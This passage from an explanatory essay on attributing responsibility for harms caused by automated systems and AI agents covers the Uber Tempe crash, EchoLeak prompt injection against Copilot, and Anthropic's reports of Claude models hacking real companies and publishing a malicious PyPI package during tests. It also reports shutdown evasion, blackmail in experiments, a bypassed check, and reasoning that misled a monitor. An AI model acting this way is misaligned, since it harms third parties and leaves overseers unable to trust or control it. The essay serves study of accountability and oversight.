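| State of Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Required no safety plan | It apparently considered a person in the vehicle to be enough |

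The last column is meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think a danger was obvious because one knows the outcome. The MIT course teaches investigators to assume that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job". Pointing out what someone should have done does not explain why they did something else, and without an explanation the next person may well do the same.

The course's main example shows how much this can add. In 2006 the crew of a Comair airliner in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew had not used the available cues to work out where they were and had not checked that they were on the right runway. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot who analyzed the accident with CAST, found that construction had changed the taxi route and that the crew's airport diagram did not match it. The airport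 had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair's internal process did not pass it on to the crew, and the controller's recorded broadcast also left it out. The controller was doing two jobs on too little sleep. The pilots also broke a rule by chatting about something other than the flight. Nelson traced the conversation partly to Comair's bankruptcy and its demands for wage cuts, which pilots often talked about.

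The weakness of this approach is that almost any conduct makes some sense to the person doing it. CAST can explain why Vasquez picked up the phone, but it has no step for deciding whether a reasonable person would have put it away. The course explicitly teaches that "Blame is for the courts".

The NTSB called an earlier 26.5-second look downward by Vasquez "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", and it called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both can be true, since people who grow complacent still choose what to do with their spare attention. But calling the distraction deliberate puts the fault mainly on Vasquez, while calling it typical suggests that Uber should have expected it from its drivers and planned for it.

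### What prosecutors made of the same crash

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, Arizona, decided that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken over the case because the local prosecutor's office had a potential conflict of interest. She gave no detailed reasons in her short letter. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

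The two inquiries decided different things about Vasquez. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but, by its own rules, took no position on fault. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Vasquez was the only one convicted, and her offense was endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. A person can commit it without anyone getting hurt, whereas negligent homicide requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant caused a death. Her conviction therefore established that she had behaved recklessly but left open whether she had caused Herzberg's death.

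The difference is larger for Uber. The NTSB could name an "inadequate safety culture" as the source of three contributing factors without showing that any manager had committed a crime. A prosecutor must prove a specific offense, including the state of mind it requires, beyond reasonable doubt, and a weak safety culture usually consists of many decisions that each looked tolerable. Polk's decision is therefore poor evidence that Uber took reasonable care. That is a question for a civil court, but none decided it for Herzberg's death because Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks.

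### Three groups of causes for AI agents

Uber's software followed rules that engineers could read, so investigators could say exactly why it ignored Herzberg's earlier positions. An AI agent built on a language model is harder to explain. Ezell and colleagues adapt the human factors approach to such agents by sorting causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
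- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may fail or have more access than it needs, or the agent may read something false or malicious.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in what the agent did with its information. The agent may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate cognitive errors with a coding agent that is adding payments to a website. The agent might overlook code that already exists (observation), not realize that subscribers need to be billed repeatedly (understanding), build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available (decision), or forget to handle errors (action). They use these categories only to help an investigator form hypotheses and check them against the transcript, without claiming that agents think like people.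 The check has limits because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its output.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and the other two groups help explain them. Even the developer can find it hard to identify system factors. After an April 2025 update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users, the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done harm only in combination.

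Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked example. Researchers found this vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. Ezell and colleagues identify a cause in each group. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop the confidential information from leaving (system). The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read (contextual). Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway (cognitive).

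Public information does not show which of those two errors occurred, and the answer would affect how to fix the problem and how to judge Microsoft. If Copilot could not tell the instructions apart, Microsoft needed to mark or filter untrusted text. If Copilot identified the attack and still followed the attacker's instructions, the model's training had probably failed as well. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would need the agent's logs and reasoning, along with documentation of Microsoft's defenses.

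Blaming the developer for system factors and the deployer for contextual factors would be unreliable. Ezell and colleagues say that some causes fit both groups, and they advise choosing whichever group helps most in finding a fix. An investigator who follows that advice may list a badly specified goal as contextual because rewording the task is easier than retraining the model. That choice makes sense for preventing a repeat, but it doesn't justify blaming the deployer.

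The scheme also leaves out human supervisors. It borrows from methods that treat supervision as a separate level, yet its detailed list of factors has no heading for a person who approved an action without reading it, looked away, or had too little time to step in. In the AWS interruption, the role that let Kiro delete the environment would count as excessive tool access, but the missing second approver would not fit anywhere. In Tempe, the scheme would cover the misclassifications but not Vasquez and her phone. The gap does not affect EchoLeak, because the attack needed no action from the user and nobody was reviewing Copilot's steps. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, so an investigator could add a fourth group for the people who were supposed to watch the agent and for those who managed them.

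### Where the search stops, and how much each cause counts

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Leveson (2004) argued that the accident model investigators use influences what data they collect and what causes they find. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare course, investigators often stop arbitrarily, at the point where a part broke or an operator made what looks in hindsight like an error. CAST goes further, but in the Comair example it stops at the Federal Aviation Administration, the outermost controller. The agency's funding battles with Congress appear only as context. An investigator could just as well treat Congress as a controller and ask why it acted as it did.

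The NTSB made choices of this kind in Tempe. It criticized the federal road safety agency for having no standards for automated driving and an inadequate process for assessing companies' safety reports. Yet its statement of cause names Arizona but not the federal agency. The statement also omits the city of Tempe, whose median strip had bricks laid in a pattern that looked like a path to the road where Herzberg crossed. Signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. These omissions do little harm in a safety investigation, because the NTSB can send recommendations to anyone. In a dispute over fault, a party that the investigator never considered may escape paying, and the others may have to cover its share.

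Counting the causes doesn't give shares of responsibility either. The NTSB lists three contributing factors for Uber and then says that all three resulted from Uber's safety culture, so Uber's contribution could count as three causes or one. A more detailed investigation of Arizona might have found three failures there too. The NTSB ranks Vasquez's inattention above the other causes by labeling it the "probable cause", but it doesn't measure how far above, and it didn't choose the label to divide responsibility.

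The what-if tests come closer to measuring each cause's contribution, because they concern the outcome itself. They suggest that either an attentive driver or Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the death. Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to run without that braking therefore both look like but-for causes, but neither test gives a reason to split responsibility 60/40 between them.

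## Measuring how much each contributor changed the outcome

The NTSB could not rerun the last four seconds before the Tempe crash with Vasquez off her phone, so it had to calculate stopping distances to work out what an attentive driver would have done. With an AI agent, an investigator can come close to such a rerun. If the developer still has the model and the transcript, the investigator can restart the agent from a recorded point, change one thing in its input, and see whether it still takes the harmful action. Researchers call this resampling.

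One rerun proves little because language models generate text partly at random, and the same agent may act differently next time. Investigators therefore rerun the agent many times under each condition and compare how often the harm occurs. Suppose an agent deletes a database in 80 of 100 reruns with the engineer's original instructions and in 10 of 100 with clearer ones. Clearer instructions would have prevented about seven in eight of the deletions, so the original wording was probably a but-for cause.

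As the example suggests, resampling can test the effect of people's actions as well as the agent's. The instructions, permissions and warnings that people gave the agent are part of its input, so an investigator can edit them and resample. To test the agent's contribution, the investigator can keep the input the same and substitute a different model.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses of the same incidents

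In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from that search. All three happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models could reach the real internet.

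- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
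- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the target down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic judged in July that these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of a simulation. It still criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

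On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. It still called the misconfiguration the proximate cause, but it now also found two kinds of misalignment in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had said.

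The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

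The two diagnoses differ less about causes than their wording suggests. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, which makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause of all of them. That leaves open whether a better-behaved model would have stopped once it was on the internet. Anthropic answered that question mostly by reading transcripts in July and by running experiments in September.

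### What made the models stop

Anthropic's researchers edited each transcript near a harmful step and let the model continue for one or more turns. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. A language model then graded whether the original model still took the harmful step. The table gives the main results.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
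|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | No clear change; about 45 percent still acted outside the test environment at the point where the model had committed to its plan |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | None continued by the original route; 22 percent looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder to touch only systems named in the task | 90 percent stopped when the reminder came last; 40 percent when it came three turns earlier |
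| Research model | Nothing, starting from where it had originally stopped | 5.5 percent stopped within ten actions |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | None stopped |
| Research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | All stopped |
| Research model | Allowed it to end the task if the environment had failed | All gave up within four turns of finding that the target was down |
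| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 69 percent acted against the real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | About 67 percent acted |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23 percent acted, nearly all of them only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | None acted |

The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed in the simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. At the point where it committed to publishing the package, signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It did abandon the original route when the evidence left no room for doubt, so it was not indifferent to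 causing harm, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. So it could recognize the evidence, but its earlier actions and statements seem to have affected how it read each new piece.

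In July's account, the research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic resampled its actions from the same point, it usually carried on. A 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions would add up to roughly even odds of stopping after about 120 actions if the stretches were independent, but Anthropic does not know whether they are. Either way, one run that ended well was weak evidence that newer models behave better.

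Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, so further proof of the company's existence made no difference. It lacked any sign that it did not have permission, and it raised that question on its own in only 1.5 percent of the unedited reruns.

People could have made several of the effective changes from the start. The original instructions did not name the permitted systems, and the research model had no approved way to give up. Both omissions therefore look like human contributions to the harm. Their size is harder to estimate, because a limit stated once at the beginning might have lost its effect long before it was needed. A reminder lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

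Anthropic had also run the tests without the safeguards that accompany its public models, to measure what the models could do. When it later checked the transcripts against those safeguards, it found that the filters for Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three main incidents. A classifier that reviews the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, would have denied 66 percent of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55 percent of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7 percent of those by the research model. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, but about half when the researchers hid the model's stated reasoning from it. That reasoning, which argued that nothing was real, had misled the monitor and might have misled a human reviewer too.

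A developer can also test a training decision after the fact. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible to finish properly and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found it much more usable. Later, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. But the experiment measured a general tendency, so it doesn't show how likely the PyPI incident would have been with the other version.

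### How far to trust the reruns

Asking a model why it did something is a risky shortcut, as Anthropic's results show. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output suggested doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed, but it can contain false details, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

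Reruns avoid relying on the model's self-reports, but their results depend on where they start. A model restarted in the middle of an attack has a long record of its own attack in its context, and may continue partly for that reason. Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment in roughly 74 to 89 percent of reruns from an early point and in about 45 percent from a slightly later one. The two points involved different decisions, so neither figure is the model's overall rate of misbehavior. An investigator who chose only one could make the model look considerably better or worse.

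Starting from the beginning avoids this problem but requires a replica of the whole situation. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could not be completed within the stated limits, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behavior. More fundamentally, a replica can't reproduce the original mistake of taking reality for a simulation, because the replica is a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

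Comparisons between versions of the same rerun are more reliable than any single rate, because a flaw in the grading or the replica will often affect both versions. The drop from 69 percent to zero when an operator prohibited access is therefore better evidence than the 69 percent rate alone.

Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own product. The September findings went against the company's interest, which is a reason to take them seriously, although the accompanying finding that newer models do better did not. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That investigation does not appear to be public yet. METR's *Updates* listed no report on it as of November 23, 2026, though the list leaves out some of METR's work. In October, METR published a review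 by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

### The case for model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this kind of inquiry should become a field, which it calls model forensics. It defines a bad action as misalignment if the AI system took it knowing that it violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. The difference affects the remedy. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough, but an agent deliberately escaping oversight will look for a way around the filter.

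The post mainly argues that alarming behavior often has a dull explanation, and it lists ten examples. In two of them, part of the cause was something a person had written. In one experiment, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and what looked like self-preservation disappeared once researchers told them. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs when they were threatening to delete it. The rate fell to 18 percent without a line in its instructions that told it to consider what the situation meant for its goals.

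Forensics tests explanations of a model's behavior by making predictions that could fail. The post describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking on a coding task in which old errors caused a check to block it from saving its work. In 13 percent of runs, it bypassed the check, against instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it also knew that the developer would object, it should have tried to hide what it had done. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the check. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also acknowledged that the model might have misunderstood the test.

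Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit well into either misalignment or mistake. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so it may not have *known* that it was violating its instructions. But it had considered early on that the internet might be real, and had written that publishing the package would then be wrong, so it is hard to say that it caused harm without realizing it. Anthropic ended up calling this recklessness, the word lawyers have long used for seeing a risk and carrying on regardless.

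None of this is possible unless someone has kept enough data to restart the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a snapshot of the agent's files as the minimum, and even then the websites and services the agent used will have changed. The model also has to be available, and Wijk and colleagues did not have the main model from the Hugging Face attack.

### Degree of responsibility

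Reruns show how much one change matters. To compare several contributors that each mattered, an investigator needs a rule for turning those results into a number for each. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a rule for cases where everyone knows what happened. It starts from the observation that causation is all or nothing, while responsibility seems to come in degrees.

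Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, changing any single vote would not have changed the result. For one vote to be decisive, five of the others would have to change sides, making the result 6–5. Chockler and Halpern define a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that contribution decisive. In the 11–0 election, *k* is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.

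Each of these numbers lies between 0 and 1, but together they can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. The degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. In a variant from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and all 11 go to the winner. The larger voter's degree is 1, and the smaller voter's is 1/2 because those three votes would become decisive if the larger voter split the eight evenly.

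The measure is useful when a harm had more causes than were needed to produce it. If two agents send the same delete command at once, each has a degree of 1/2, because either command would be decisive without the other. The measure is less useful in the more common case where several things all had to go wrong. According to the newspaper's account of the AWS interruption, Kiro's choice to delete and the role that permitted it were both but-for causes, so each gets a degree of 1 and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

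It also gives awkward results for approvals, because adding careless approvers lowers each one's degree of responsibility even though nobody has become more careful. Suppose a change needs one engineer's approval and three engineers approve it without reading it. Each has a degree of 1/3, since the other two would have to withhold approval before that engineer's approval became decisive. If nine more engineers also approved it without reading it, each engineer's degree would fall to 1/12.

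Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, degree of blame, which accounts for what a contributor knew by averaging the contributor's degree of responsibility over the possibilities as that contributor saw them. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

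An engineer who approves a deletion in the reasonable belief that the agent is working on a test copy may have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame close to 0. But this measure also lowers the blame of anyone who reasons badly in their own favor. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was continuing anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. By its own estimates, its degree of blame for any resulting harm would have fallen because it had persuaded itself that the risk was lower. To avoid this, an investigator has to use what a careful contributor would have believed on the same evidence instead of what the actual contributor believed. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 mostly recognized real systems, which suggests that a careful estimate would have been much higher than 5 percent.

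### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a harm into shares, one for each contributor. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members. To apply it to harm, analysts add the contributors' errors one at a time, record how much each error raises the risk, and average each error's increases over every possible order.

Take an invented case. A bookkeeper tells an AI agent to "clear out the old clients", without explaining that this means archiving their files. The agent deletes the files without checking whether copies exist. Suppose an investigator estimates the risk of permanent loss as follows:

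- 0 if the bookkeeper gives clear instructions and the agent checks for copies;
- 0.10 with only the agent's error;
- 0.05 with only the bookkeeper's error;
- 0.80 with both.

There are two orders to consider.

| Order | Added by the agent's error | Added by the bookkeeper's error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error first | 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| Bookkeeper's error first | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.05 |
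| Average | 0.425 | 0.375 |

The averages add up to the full risk of 0.80, so the agent's share is 0.425/0.80, or 53 percent, and the bookkeeper's is 47 percent.

Those percentages look more precise than they are. The risks from each error alone add up to only 0.15. The other 0.65 exists because the errors occurred together, and the Shapley value divides it equally, giving 0.325 to each. An equal division is reasonable, since neither error could have produced the extra risk without the other, but it is a convention that the facts don't require, and it determines most of the result here. Someone could instead divide the whole risk in proportion to the risk each error would have created alone, which would give the agent 67 percent and the bookkeeper 33 percent.

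Resampling could supply some of the numbers. An investigator would run the original agent with the original instructions, then change only the instructions, then only the agent, and then both. Anthropic changed the instructions and the models in separate experiments, so its published results do not cover all four combinations. The number of combinations also doubles with each added contributor, so three contributors require eight and six require 64. And a rerun usually measures how often an agent takes a harmful step, not how often someone suffers a loss.

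### Why these shares are not shares of fault

The Shapley calculation does not include what the bookkeeper knew, how hard it would have been to write a clearer instruction, or whether anyone had warned the firm about the agent. The bookkeeper's share would be 47 percent whether the bookkeeper made a mistake when tired or knowingly put the clients' files at risk. Courts usually consider such differences when they assign percentages of fault.

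A contributor can have a causal share without doing anything wrong. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target. It probably wouldn't have been attacked under a different name, so a calculation that included its choice of name would assign it part of the harm. Most people would leave the name out because the company was entitled to it, but that is a judgment about fault, and someone has to make it before calculating the shares.

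Deciding what counts as careful takes the same kind of judgment. The figure of 0.05 for the bookkeeper's error alone assumes that a careful agent checks for copies and asks about anything ambiguous. Suppose the investigator decides that a careful agent need only check for copies, and that such an agent would still lose the files 40 percent of the time when the instruction was vague. The 0.05 then becomes 0.40. The agent's average falls to 0.25 and the bookkeeper's rises to 0.55, so the split between agent and bookkeeper moves from 53/47 to 31/69, even though neither did anything differently.

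Anthropic's data show how much the choice of comparison can matter with real models. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and had nine models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, most of the others between 53 and 67 percent, and Opus 5 every time. Using Mythos 5 therefore made an enormous difference compared with using Opus 5, but a moderate one compared with using a typical model. Opus 5 is also newer, so using it as the standard would mean judging Mythos 5 against a model Anthropic may not have been able to build at the time. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, so an investigator who treated it as the careful agent there would conclude that the research model's conduct had changed nothing.

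An investigator can try several careful agents and report how the result changes. The bookkeeper's half of the calculation is harder to check, because a person who has seen the files disappear can't give the instruction again without knowing what happened. The investigator has to estimate what a careful person would have done by looking at how other people perform the same task with the same information and in the same amount of time.

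## Judging the human supervisor

A supervisor who fails to stop an agent's mistake is at fault only if a careful person in the same position would have stopped it. To decide this, an investigator has to establish what the supervisor could see, how much time they had, what training and authority they had, and whether people can keep doing the job well for as long as it lasts.

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve a command. If the screen shows that the command will delete the live customer database, a careful engineer would refuse. If it shows only the name of a script that the agent wrote, the engineer would have to open the script to find the deletion, and may not have the training to understand it. An engineer who spots the problem may still be unable to prevent it, for example if only a manager can halt the release. If the agent makes 200 such requests a day, it may be unrealistic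 to expect anyone to read them all carefully.

### Takeover time and complacency

A supervisor needs more time when the situation requires more thought. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article about cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises, people can begin a reflex response in a fraction of a second but can easily need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation. Studies suggest that about seven seconds may be enough for drivers to take over safely from automation.

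A warning helps a supervisor a great deal. In test-track experiments, drivers who were asked to take over before the danger came into view, after up to 15 minutes of automation, performed about as well as they did after a long stretch of manual driving. When drivers had to notice the danger for themselves, requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier or prevent crashes. The Tempe safety driver also had to notice the danger unaided, because the SUV sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

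Noticing a danger unprompted is hard, partly because of automation complacency. Onnasch and colleagues (2013) combined 18 studies from process control, supervisory control and aviation, and found that more automation improved people's routine performance but made them less aware of what was going on and less able to recover when something went wrong.

A related problem is automation bias, or trusting a machine despite evidence against it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, yet every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

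Supervisors may fail to monitor a machine out of complacency, or monitor it but accept its output too readily because of automation bias. Neither tendency excuses a supervisor who chooses to watch a film instead of monitoring the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

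One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters where the accident began.

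The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information, but it was confusing. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Once the nose was high enough, the computer classified the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where pilots mostly monitor the systems.

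Elish also explains how official rules can produce this result. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, under these rules only the pilot can have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that they had received no dose. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had traced the fault to software before most people heard about it. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber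 was probably not at fault.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. They also concern public perception more than court judgments. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Bad instruments can make a mistake understandable, but an investigator still has to ask whether a careful operator with the same instruments would have made it.

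### Why a supervisor can still be at fault

Supervisors have usually agreed to watch the system, often for pay, and other people rely on them to do it. They may be the last people able to prevent the harm, and they would have less reason to try if nobody could hold them responsible. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

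Prosecutors have argued that the human is ultimately responsible for safety even when automation is steering and braking. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman discuss two cases where they did so in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), the Tempe prosecution and that of a Tesla owner who pleaded no contest over deaths that occurred while Autopilot was on. Widen and Koopman find the argument consistent with the limited case law, but they object that prosecutors ignored complacency as an excuse, though complacency may have helped both defendants avoid jail.

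Carmakers argue that a driver who has to supervise the automation constantly is fully responsible when it fails. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, thinks this is probably wrong both as a description of US law and as a policy, because carmakers have worked hard to make the public trust these features. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress, for example, that one company was telling customers they would be able to play video games while its car drove, but would not commit to taking responsibility for a crash while they were playing.

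A supervisor's agreement to watch is weaker grounds for blame if the company suggested that watching was hardly necessary, and stronger grounds if the supervisor disregarded a clear warning or broke a rule whose purpose was obvious.

### People who approve a coding agent's actions

An engineer who supervises a coding agent can usually take as long as needed to answer a request, because the agent waits, but the number of requests makes supervision difficult. Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans, so they can be critical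 when they have something substantial to consider.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews commands instead of a person, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

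The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in finding that people review badly. Even so, engineers who caught three times as many as the testers did would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

If most people would have approved a command under the same conditions, it is hard to call one engineer careless for approving it. The comparison isn't decisive, because usual practice can itself be careless, but it does mean that an investigator should find out how the request was worded and how many came before it. If the first request of the day is a plainly worded one to delete the live database, approving it is much worse than approving a cryptic request after 60 harmless ones.

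Many users give up part of this supervision in advance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Five percent of users allow any command outright, and another 43 percent have written rules that look narrower but have nearly the same effect, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. The setting that turns off the checks is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", so anyone who uses it on an important live system has had a clear warning and time to think about it. A user who allows all Python commands may not realize that a Python command can delete almost anything.

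*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but an interruption after a deletion comes too late. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people were paying less attention.

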